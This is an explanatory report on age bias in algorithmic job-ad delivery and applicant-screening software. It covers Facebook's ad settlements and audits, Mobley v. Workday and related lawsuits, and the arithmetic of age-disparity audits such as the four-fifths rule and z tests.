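The ACLU, a civil liberties group, counted 56 age-bias charges that one law firm had brought since January 2018. In 2019 the EEOC found "reasonable cause" to believe that seven employers had broken the law by keeping women, older workers or both from seeing job advertisements on Facebook. ProPublica reported that these appeared to be the agency's first rulings on targeted advertising. Such a finding leads to conciliation and does not bind a court.

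### What Facebook's 2019 settlement changed

The union had also filed an EEOC charge against Facebook, in January 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Communications Workers of America v. Facebook*, the charge proceeded together with one about sex discrimination. Facebook settled these and several housing cases in March 2019. It agreed to stop advertisers of jobs, housing and credit from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code, and to use software to identify job advertisements and block any with an age limit.

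This dealt with employers' choice of audience but not with Facebook's. The company agreed to study whether its delivery system might reproduce the same exclusion, but did not promise to act on the findings. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues later argued that removing the settings also gave the delivery system more control over who saw the ads and made it harder for advertisers to correct a skewed audience.

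One of the replacement tools had the same proxy problem as résumé screening. Facebook let employers upload a list of people, such as current staff, and found other users who resembled them. After the settlement it offered job advertisers a version called Special Ad Audiences, whose algorithm ignored age, gender and ZIP code. Sapiezynski and colleagues tested it in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) by uploading lists of 10,000 voters from a single age group. The list of 18- to 24-year-olds still produced an almost entirely young audience, and the list of people over 65 produced a mainly older one. The new tool was slightly less skewed than the old one. An employer with a young workforce could therefore have reached young people by uploading its staff list, without choosing an age and perhaps without noticing. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since withdrawn the tool.

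### How a delivery system skews an audience on its own

When a user opens Facebook, an automated auction determines which advertisement fills each available slot. The platform scores each advertisement by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and then adding a score for the advertisement's quality. The advertiser sets a budget, and the platform usually bids on the advertiser's behalf.

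Suppose a click is worth $10 to an employer, and the system estimates that a 30-year-old has a 2% chance of clicking and a 60-year-old a 1% chance. Leaving quality aside, the job advertisement scores 20 cents with the first person and 10 cents with the second. If the best rival in both auctions scores 15 cents, only the 30-year-old sees the job. This happens because of the difference in predicted clicks, even though the employer asked for all ages. If sellers of some other product pay heavily to reach older people, they will also crowd out job advertisements in front of that group.

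In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali and colleagues found that some Facebook housing advertisements reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others with the same targeting and budget reached audiences that were about 51% Black. The skew was often present from the start of a run, before users had much chance to react, which suggested that Facebook was classifying the advertisements' images automatically. The study measured race and gender, and Meta has changed the system several times since.

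A skewed audience for a job ad may reflect who is qualified rather than discrimination. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, a 2021 audit, therefore used the qualified and available users whom the campaign targeted as its baseline. It found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but no such skew on LinkedIn.

*Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) is the most recent controlled audit to measure age. The researchers bought 100 stock photographs of people of different ages, sexes and races, and used them in advertisements for a project management career guide that were identical except for the photograph. The advertisements ran for 24 hours. The researchers drew the target audience from voter records in Florida and North Carolina, balanced by race and sex within each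 age group. Facebook reported the ages of the people who saw each advertisement.

When ads pictured adults younger than middle age, 70.5% of the audience was 45 or older, compared with 80.5% when they pictured elderly people. After adjustment for the race and sex of the person pictured, showing an elderly person rather than a younger adult raised the share of viewers aged 65 or over by 11.8 percentage points. An employer that illustrates its job ads with pictures of young adults may therefore be shifting its audience towards younger people without changing any targeting settings.

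People aged 45 or older made up 58% of those targeted but a larger share of those each picture reached, so automated delivery doesn't always favour the young. When the researchers limited the audience to people under 45 and used computer-generated faces, middle-aged and elderly faces made no significant difference. They also ran real job advertisements for 11 occupations, from lawyer to lumber worker, but used only adult faces and reported results only for race and gender. There still seems to be no controlled test of how job advertisements reach older people.

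### The truckers' charge against Meta

Real Women in Trucking, a non-profit group for female truck drivers, filed a charge against Meta with the EEOC in December 2022. It used Meta's own figures on who had seen real job advertisements. Its lawyers' announcement, Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), alleges that people aged 55 or older made up 28% of US Facebook users interested in job hunting but a much smaller share of many audiences:

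| Job advertised | Share of audience aged 55 or older, as alleged |
|---|---|
| Home care aide | 1% |
| Heating and cooling technician | 2% |
| Roof installer | 3% |
| Administrative assistant | 6% |
| Mechanic | 9% |
| Truck driver | 11% |
| Housekeeping and food service | 13% |

The group also alleged that in September 2022 Meta published three advertisements that were limited by age, two to people under 55 and one to people under 65, although the 2019 settlement required Meta to block such advertisements. Meta replied that fairness in advertising was "an industry-wide challenge" and that it was working on this with civil rights groups and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022).

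The table is suggestive but doesn't isolate the cause. The group chose about 80 advertisements from the many thousands that appear on Facebook each day. Comparing each advertisement's audience with everyone interested in job hunting doesn't account for the possibility that fewer people over 55 want roofing jobs. That explanation is less plausible for administrative work and home care, which employ many older people.

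The AARP Foundation had joined the charge by December 2023. According to AARP (2023), the aim was for the EEOC to apply to Meta itself the position it took on employers in 2019. No outcome appears to be public. The EEOC's September 2025 order to stop disparate-impact investigations may have ended the charge. The National Law Review reported that people whose charges rested solely on disparate impact were to receive a notice of their right to sue. It is unclear whether this charge did, because the group also alleges that Meta's system steers jobs towards the people it associates with those jobs, which could amount to intentional discrimination.

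Meta does have a system that could correct such a skew. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements, it built the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids while an advertisement runs. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that Meta voluntarily extended it to job and credit advertisements. The system compares each group's share of the eligible audience with its share of the impressions actually delivered:

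variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Meta must keep the variance below 10% for most housing advertisements. The system measures gender and estimated race, but not age. If it also measured age, and the truckers' figures roughly reflected eligible and delivered impressions, the truck driver advertisement would have a variance of ½ × (|28 − 11| + |72 − 89|), or 17%, well over the housing limit.

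However, extending the system to age might not help older job seekers much. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical campaigns with and without it, and found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement's targets also count impressions, which Meta could balance by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few users. The researchers found that splitting the budget between groups, instead of using the system, reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

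### Showing injury from an unseen advertisement

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires that she personally suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Someone who was turned down for a job can easily show this, but someone who never saw the advertisement usually has difficulty.

Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman in Washington, D.C., sued property companies that had limited their Facebook advertisements for apartments to users aged 50 or younger. She had already lost a suit over financial services advertisements in *Opiotennione v. Facebook, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2020) because she had not shown an injury. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, rejected the housing case too in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025).

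She argued that the companies had denied her the same chance younger people had of receiving the advertisements. The judges answered that discrimination against a group does not by itself injure each member of it. "Millions of people could say the same," Judge Rushing wrote of her complaint that she had never seen the advertisements. Many younger users had not received them either. The companies had also targeted by other criteria, such as an interest in pets or luxury goods, and Facebook's algorithm made the final selection, so whether she would have seen any of the advertisements without the age limit was speculative. She had waited for advertisements to appear instead of looking for apartments on the companies' websites, where anyone could find the information.

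The claims arose under local housing and consumer laws, but the standing rule is constitutional and would apply equally to an ADEA claim over a job. Amazon's argument about its public careers page would closely fit the last part of the reasoning. The weakness in the reasoning is that advertising exists to reach people who haven't gone looking. An employer advertising on Facebook hopes to reach people like an experienced mechanic who isn't reading company websites, and an age limit that excludes her leaves her no chance of hearing about the job that way.

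One way for plaintiffs to meet the court's objections is to ask for something and be refused it. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision on housing, two friends of different races ran the same search on Facebook Marketplace at the same time, and one did not receive advertisements that the other did. The Ninth Circuit held that this was enough, and the Fourth Circuit distinguished the case on that ground instead of rejecting it. Two job seekers aged 30 and 60 could run the same test on any platform that lets people search its job advertisements, but not for advertisements that appear only in a feed.

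A second way is to identify a particular job. Judge Freeman required the plaintiffs in the T-Mobile case to show that they were qualified for and interested in particular jobs, then gave them the means to identify those jobs. According to Law Street Media, she accepted that losing the chance to apply could count as an injury, but that losing the job itself could not. A licensed truck driver looking for work who could point to a nearby trucking company hiring through age-capped ads would have a much stronger claim than Opiotennione did.

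State courts are a third option. The constitutional standing requirement applies only in federal courts, and the ADEA lets people sue in state court, though they must still be "aggrieved" in the Act's sense. If the employer moved the case to federal court and then argued that the plaintiff lacked standing there, the judge would normally have to send it back to state court.

In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), Samantha Liapes, who used Facebook and wanted insurance, alleged that the company had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex, both through the audience settings it gave insurers and through its own delivery system. The California Court of Appeal held that these allegations were enough to state a claim under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a state law that bars intentional discrimination by businesses. It did not decide whether they were true. The result may not carry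 over to job advertisements, because California courts don't apply the Unruh Act to the relationship between employer and employee. However, a platform that carries another company's vacancy is not the job seeker's employer.

The EEOC could avoid the problem by suing an employer itself, because it enforces the law on the public's behalf and does not have to show that it was injured. Some European courts go further and hear cases with no identified victim.

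### Whether the platform is liable

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Section 230 doesn't protect an employer, which is responsible for its own advertisement and age limit. Facebook relied on both Section 230 and a lack of standing in a housing case that the law firm Reed Smith described, but the trial judge dismissed the case for lack of standing.

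The main answer comes from a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision about Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that made users state their sex and sexual orientation and then filtered listings by the answers. The court held that a site loses its immunity for unlawful content that it helps to develop. (Roommates.com eventually won because housing law did not cover the choice of a flatmate.) The plaintiffs in *Liapes* and *Vargas* used the same reasoning against Facebook's advertising tools, and both courts accepted it at an early stage. Platforms reply that an age menu is a neutral tool that advertisers can use lawfully. *Cline* gives that reply some support, since an employer may advertise only to people over 60.

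Section 230 immunity should be harder to claim when the delivery system excludes older people on its own, because no outside party chose to exclude them. Courts have disagreed about whether the immunity covers algorithmic recommendations. The Second Circuit held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that it does, because deciding which users see which material is part of what a publisher does. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's recommendations are its own expression and fall outside section 230. Neither case concerned jobs. *Anderson* seems the better guide for advertisements, since the complaint is that the platform withheld a vacancy from some people, not that publishing it was unlawful.

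Even if section 230 did not protect the platform, a plaintiff would still have to show that the ADEA covers it. Section 4(e) applies to employers, unions and employment agencies, and a federal court in California held in 1970 that a newspaper did not become an employment agency by printing job advertisements in columns divided by sex. Unlike a newspaper, Facebook selects the individuals who will see each advertisement and tries to find those most likely to respond. That looks closer to an employment agency's work, but the argument is largely untested in court.

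### What outsiders can audit

*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) used the platform's public archive to study more than 110,000 political advertisements from the 2024 European Parliament election. The data included each advertisement's sponsor, spending and number of impressions by gender and six age groups. A second dataset gave the ages and genders that the advertiser had targeted. Where both are available, an outside auditor can tell whether an age skew came from the advertiser's age limit or from the platform's delivery. If a job advertisement was open to everyone aged 18 and over and only 2% of its viewers were over 55, the employer's age setting did not cause the skew.

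The researchers could not see whether advertisers had targeted by interest, job title or location, and these settings might have skewed the audience by age. For example, a job advertisement aimed at people with a junior job title could miss older users whatever the algorithm did. An auditor who buys her own advertisements avoids this problem because she controls every setting, and Facebook will report the age of her audience. LinkedIn's reports give advertisers no age breakdown, which makes the method much harder to use there. The auditor also learns only about her own advertisements, but an employer can check its real vacancies for free by opening the report Facebook already provides.

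Only the platform can see why someone was not shown an advertisement. It holds the estimated chance of a click for each user, the bids, the make-up of the eligible audience and the record of each auction. Even the outside reviewer whom Meta pays to verify its housing settlement receives only totals every four months and, as Imana and colleagues point out, mostly repeats Meta's calculations using Meta's data. These records could also help a plaintiff establish standing. Meta could in principle identify a 58-year-old mechanic who was eligible to see a job advertisement, re-run the auction with the age effect removed, and calculate whether the mechanic would have seen it, which the Fourth Circuit treated as speculation. A plaintiff can get those records only through a court order, and a federal court is unlikely to grant one if it has already dismissed her case for lack of standing.

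## Mobley v. Workday and the evidence needed to sue a software vendor

Villarreal and Kleber sued the companies that turned them down, whereas Derek Mobley sued only the software vendor, Workday. This let him challenge more than a hundred rejections in one lawsuit, filed in February 2023. But nobody had settled whether discrimination law covers software vendors, and most of the records he would need to prove his claim belong to employers he did not sue.

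Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and has been rejected every time. One was a post at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working on contract in a job that allegedly required the same qualifications. Another was at the insurer Unum, which rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

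### Workday as the employers' agent

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Mobley then argued that the federal discrimination laws cover Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent of the employers that used it. Lin ruled on these arguments on 12 July in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

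The judge rejected the employment agency theory. The law defines an employment agency as one that procures employees, which she read to mean finding candidates for an employer. Mobley had not alleged enough to show that Workday did this. By his own account, he usually found vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn, which then sent him to Workday's platform.

Lin accepted the agent theory. Title VII, the ADEA and the disability law all define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Lin held that a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Appeals courts elsewhere had already applied this rule to outside administrators. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance* (1982), the Second Circuit found a benefits administrator liable under Title VII because it calculated pensions from mortality tables that led to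 higher payments for men. Lin observed that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

Workday argued at the hearing that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin ruled that Workday had raised the argument too late, but she answered it anyway. In *Miller*, the Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect individual employees of limited means, whose employers could control them, whereas Workday is a large company, and Mobley alleged that its customers do not closely control its algorithms.

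She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool do not know this. The lawyer conceded that no one could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew. So unless the vendor were liable as an agent, no one would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The same problem would arise with a hidden filter on graduation years.

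The theory covers only vendors whose software does more than apply the employer's criteria. Lin wrote that if an employer uses software to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40, the vendor is no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet program would be. Presumably, the vendor would also not be liable for a seven-year experience cap that an employer enters as a knockout question.

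That line makes the midnight rejection ambiguous. The timing strongly suggests that no recruiter read the application, but a knockout question written by Unum would have produced the same email. Mobley only had to make his account plausible at that stage, and Lin thought he had. At trial he would need to show which program rejected him and whose rule it applied.

### The claims that survived

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday intentionally discriminated by race and age, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she did not allow Mobley to amend them. Since then, the federal age case against Workday has rested on disparate impact. If the Ninth Circuit decides that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims, the federal age case will have no claims left.

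The disparate-impact claims survived because Mobley had identified a practice (screening by algorithm), a disparity (his rejection from over 100 jobs he said he was qualified for) and a plausible link between them. Lin inferred the link from the number and speed of the rejections and from Mobley's allegation that Workday trained its systems on biased data. This is a low bar, which is appropriate before the parties have exchanged evidence. But one man's rejections are weak evidence of how a tool treats older people, because his age was not the only thing that stayed the same across his applications.

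### The objection that employers decide

Workday has denied wrongdoing throughout. It says its customers control how applicants are sorted, reviewed and rejected, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. This objection is both legal and factual.

In ordinary law, an agent acts under the control of the person it works for. But an employer that cannot see inside a vendor's algorithm seems to have little control over it, so Workday might be an independent contractor, outside the statute. Chang responds by citing the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the common law, under which a person can be an agent even if nobody supervises her professional judgement. The employer needs only a right of control, even if it never exercises that right. Employers who use Workday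 can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override them.

I would expect Workday to turn that list around, since every item on it is also evidence that the employer makes the decision.

Chang replies that the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendation, because the recommendation then works as a rejection, but not if they treat it as one input among several.

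This test is sensible, but it also helps Workday. Recruiters at one company may follow the scores closely while recruiters at another ignore them, so a court might have to look at each employer separately, as Workday says it must. Chang also treats Workday as the easy case, a vendor that rejects applicants before any person has seen their files, but that is still the plaintiffs' allegation. Workday maintains that its AI cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer. If that is true, Workday is closer to Chang's hard case.

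Lin's own approach is easier for applicants to satisfy. She wrote in 2025 that taking part in a decision is broader than making it, so passing a low score to a recruiter could count as taking part. On that view, how often recruiters follow the scores matters mainly in deciding whether the scores caused harm.

Chang would exempt a vendor that supplies a database of candidates without scoring them. Chang would also exempt a developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves, because no employer has delegated anything to the developer. The open-weight models that Bone and colleagues tested for age bias are of this second kind, so under Chang's approach an applicant rejected using one of them could sue only the employer.

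### California's own law

The plaintiffs added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which has its own rule on agents. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a medical company screened people whom employers had offered jobs. Kristina Raines lost her offer after refusing to answer a health question she considered irrelevant and intrusive. The California Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable under the act for regulated work it does on an employer's behalf.

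On 22 June 2026 Lin applied *Raines* to Workday. According to Maatman and colleagues, she rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were, because *Raines* makes an agent liable for its own conduct. Some plaintiffs live outside California, and Workday complained that applying California law to them would subject it to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", as Law360 reported. Lin replied that the plaintiffs, wherever they live, had alleged wrongful conduct inside California, where Workday has its headquarters and allegedly designs and runs its tools.

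The ruling could matter a great deal to older applicants because California's statute covers people seeking work, and the legislature has declared that disparate impact can be used to prove age discrimination. If the Ninth Circuit reads the ADEA as the Seventh Circuit did in *Kleber*, a 60-year-old in Florida might still have a claim against Workday under California law. She could also seek damages for distress, which the ADEA does not allow. Applicants rejected by a vendor based in another state would have this fallback only if that state's law were similar.

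California has since written the agent theory into regulations that took effect in October 2025. They define an agent to include anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even if an automated system does some or all of the work.

### The three features in dispute

Workday's November 2026 filings name three challenged features, which Bot Mutiny describes. Two of them come from HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024.

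| Feature | What it does | Built by |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" | Workday |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits the vacancy | HiredScore |
| Fetch | Suggests past applicants to recruiters | HiredScore |

Each customer chooses whether to turn a feature on. Workday says the features cannot amount to a single practice because they were trained on different data and customers configure them differently.

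Fetch fits the lawsuit least well. Spotlight marks down people who have applied for a job and can be rejected, but a person whom Fetch leaves off its list may never hear of the vacancy, much like someone who is not shown an advertisement. It is harder to say whether she has been denied anything that the court would recognise.

### What the 2025 certification decided

Members of an ADEA collective must be "similarly situated". Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually check this early on, to decide whether to notify people who might join, and again after the parties have exchanged evidence. Lin completed the first step on 16 May 2025 with the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

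The standard at that step is lenient. The judge looks mainly at whether the allegations are plausible, and the only consequence is that possible members receive notice. Workday wanted a tougher test because the parties had already exchanged some evidence. Lin refused, partly because a tougher test would let defendants withhold documents until after the ruling. KEYT reported that a Workday spokesperson called the decision a "preliminary, procedural ruling" that relied on "allegations, not evidence", which is a fair description.

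The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined the phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the application automatically.

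The judge left open which scores count as a recommendation. A "low" score could count as a denial, but she told the parties to work out whether a "good" or "fair" score should too.

Workday objected that applicants differed in their qualifications, how many jobs they applied for and how often they succeeded. Lin thought this mostly irrelevant at that stage. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can establish without showing that she would have got the job. Qualifications would matter later, when the court worked out what each person was owed.

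In July 2025 the judge expanded the collective to include applicants screened with HiredScore features. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she left that question for the second stage of certification.

### How many people are involved

Many accounts of the case, including Chang's, say that Workday disclosed 1.1 billion "processed" applications. Lin's order instead quotes Workday as saying that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period.

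The 1.1 billion figure came from Workday, which was arguing that the collective would be unmanageably large. It counts applications, and one person may have sent hundreds. It also isn't limited to people over 40 or to employers that had turned on an AI feature. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits in her definition of the collective. It is not evidence that Workday's AI rejected 1.1 billion applications, and no one in the case has established how many the AI scored.

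Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs have since said that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

More than 15,000 people had joined the collective by November 2026, though joining was not simple. An August 2025 order on the notice plan described a form that an outside administrator would check to see whether the employers concerned had used Workday's AI features. The applicant's name would then go to those employers to find out whether she had been denied a recommendation. Someone still looking for work might well hesitate to have her name sent to companies she hoped would hire her.

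### Tests and records the plaintiffs could not get

Workday tests its tools for bias and says so in an "AI Fact Sheet". The plaintiffs asked for the tests. According to an earlier ruling, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), they argued that even if lawyers were involved, attorney-client privilege protects only communications about the data, not the underlying facts.

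Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday on 29 May 2026. According to Maatman and colleagues, Workday had represented that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not for business use, and that it had not sent the data to a regulator. She held that mentioning the tests in a fact sheet did not waive the privilege. Workday still had to produce the historical data underlying its audits, according to lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, whose analysis PYMNTS summarised.

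There is a reasonable case for the privilege, since a company that expects its tests to be used against it may decide not to run any. But the privilege also lets Workday tell customers it tests for bias while applicants cannot learn what it found. Secrecy can make Workday's own defense harder too. Good test results would be some of its best evidence that its tools rest on a reasonable factor other than age, but a party that relies on privileged material in court generally has to show it to the other side.

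The plaintiffs also asked for the applicant records of Workday's customers. In federal court a party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday hosts the records, but under its contract the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in them (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract lets Workday release records under a court order. Beeler held that this is not control, because Workday has no right to obtain the records on demand, and did not order Workday to produce them.

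Some of the employers the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. A year earlier, Lin had thought the same court-order clause would probably let Workday look up applicants to notify them.

The plaintiffs won access to Workday's own equal-opportunity filings. Workday screens its own applicants with the same tools, so Beeler considered the filings relevant to what the company knew about demographic gaps. They include EEO-1 reports, which employers file each year with the EEOC. Those reports break down a workforce by job category, race and sex, but not by age.

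### A case about age without any ages

According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the alleged disparities. Lin has not ruled on this account, but if it is accurate, the age claim has a serious gap in its evidence.

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to compare older applicants with younger ones. The 15,000 people who joined the case are all 40 or over, so even a complete set of their scores would not show how the same tools scored younger applicants.

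Graduation years could be used to estimate applicants' ages. Lin expected many applications to include them, and in *Heath v. Google*, an earlier age case, a court had told the parties to use them to find potential members. The estimates would contain errors, but the larger obstacle is that the years are in the employers' records, which the plaintiffs have not been able to get from Workday.

An expert with access to the three features could instead test whether changing only the graduation date changes the scores, which would not require those records. The ruling on customers' data would not prevent this test, because Workday controls its own software. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either side has presented such a test to the court.

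### The motion to break up the collective

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action as well. The proposed nationwide classes cover race, sex, age and disability. The test for certifying a class is stricter than the one Lin applied to the collective in 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' workforces, which could reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this.

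Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to dissolve the age collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It adds that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

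Workday's comparison of the plaintiffs' outcomes at different employers is weaker than it sounds. The company says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail at any employer, and people join a lawsuit like this because they have been rejected. Their outcomes would look much alike in both groups even if the features had halved older applicants' chances.

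The argument about who was scored is stronger, because being scored is part of the definition of the collective and may have to be checked person by person. At this second step, Lin must take what the Ninth Circuit calls a "more exacting look" at the evidence.

The missing ages may do more to help Workday win the age claim outright than to help it dissolve the collective. Lin noted in 2025 that if the plaintiffs fail to prove a disparate impact, they fail together, which is no reason to split them up. A loss on the merits would bind everyone who joined, whereas if Lin dissolves the collective, each of them could carry on alone, though few could afford to.

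Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Suing for disclosure instead

Two job seekers made a different kind of claim in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026. Eightfold also sells software that evaluates applicants. The complaint alleges that Eightfold profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC.

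The plaintiffs rely on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. Legislators wrote both with companies such as credit bureaus and background checkers in mind. Under the federal act, an employer that wants a consumer report on an applicant must tell her in writing and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy. She can also ask the reporting company for her file and dispute mistakes in it.

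This avoids several of Mobley's difficulties. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that the software disadvantages any group, so they need no data on other applicants. It doesn't matter whether the vendor or the employer made the decision, because the duties apply to preparing and using the report. Chang thinks the plaintiffs chose this law because Eightfold only recommends candidates to recruiters, which makes it harder to treat as an employer's agent.

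The main uncertainty is whether the act covers Eightfold. The plaintiffs must show that the company assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor can answer that it only processes an employer's own applications on the employer's behalf.

Even a win would not establish age discrimination, because a disclosed file contains one person's score. But an applicant would learn from it that software had scored her, which Workday says most of the people suing it cannot show. She would also learn this possibly in time to file an age discrimination charge.

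## How an age audit is calculated

An auditor has to compare older applicants with younger ones, because one applicant's score can't show whether a tool treats people differently by age. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but choosing which groups to compare is harder, and the same tool can pass an audit with one choice and fail badly with another.

### Rates, ratios and luck

Suppose 1,000 people apply through one screening tool, 600 of them under 40 and 400 aged 40 or over. The tool advances 180 of the younger group and 100 of the older group to a recruiter. The auditor starts with two formulas:

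selection rate = people in the group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied

impact ratio = older group's selection rate ÷ younger group's selection rate

The selection rates are 30% and 25%, so the impact ratio is 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 indicates a possible disparate impact, and this tool's ratio is slightly above that threshold.

Some gap would appear even if the tool ignored age, for the same reason that 1,000 coin tosses seldom give exactly 500 heads. The two-proportion z test compares the gap with the gaps that luck alone would usually produce:

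z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined (280 of 1,000, or 28%). The part after the division sign is the standard error, roughly the gap to expect from chance. It comes to 0.029, and 0.05 ÷ 0.029 gives a z of about 1.7. If age made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

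Courts generally look for a p-value under 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. *Subgroup Analysis in Disparate Impact Age Discrimination Cases* (McAllister, 2019) cites two 1977 Supreme Court decisions, *Castaneda v. Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, in which the justices doubted that chance could explain a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations". The tool therefore passes this test as well.

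The lack of a statistically significant difference is only weak reassurance, because the 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from a gap of 0.6 percentage points in favour of older applicants to one of 10.6 points against them. An auditor who reports only "not significant" omits this range.

### The same rates with more applicants

If every count were 100 times larger, the tool would advance 18,000 of 60,000 younger applicants and 10,000 of 40,000 older ones. The impact ratio would still be 0.83, so the tool would still pass the four-fifths rule, but z would be about 17, far too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

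The two tests give different results because z grows with the square root of the number of applicants, while the ratio doesn't depend on that number. At these selection rates, z crosses 1.96 at about 1,300 applicants. With 100,000 applicants, a gap of 0.6 percentage points would be statistically significant, and hardly any real tool would pass the significance test.

With few applicants, a tool can fail the four-fifths rule even when the difference in advancement rates is not statistically significant. If 6 of 20 younger applicants and 2 of 10 older applicants for one vacancy advance, the ratio is 0.67, but z is only 0.6. One more successful older applicant would have made the two rates identical.

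Both tests are valid: the ratio measures the size of the gap, and z measures how confident an auditor can be that chance did not cause it. For a tool that processes hundreds of thousands of applications, chance is rarely a plausible explanation, so the argument should be about the size of the gap. In the enlarged example, the tool passes the four-fifths rule, but 2,000 more older people would have reached a recruiter if it had advanced them at the younger group's rate.

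### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC (2024) reprints among its regulations. Under it, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Guidelines allow for the disagreements above. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not if the numbers are small.

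The four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines covers race, sex and ethnic group. The Guidelines expressly exclude the ADEA, and the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which dealt with selection software, was limited to Title VII. Auditors who apply the four-fifths rule to age are therefore borrowing a test written for other characteristics. Federal agencies have since moved to withdraw the Guidelines, but there was never an official standard for age that this could remove.

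*The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, an article on personnel testing, calls the rule arbitrary and quotes Shoben, who thought it ill-conceived in the year the agencies issued it. The article also criticizes the relevant section for not discussing significance testing. That criticism is a little unfair, given the exceptions just described.

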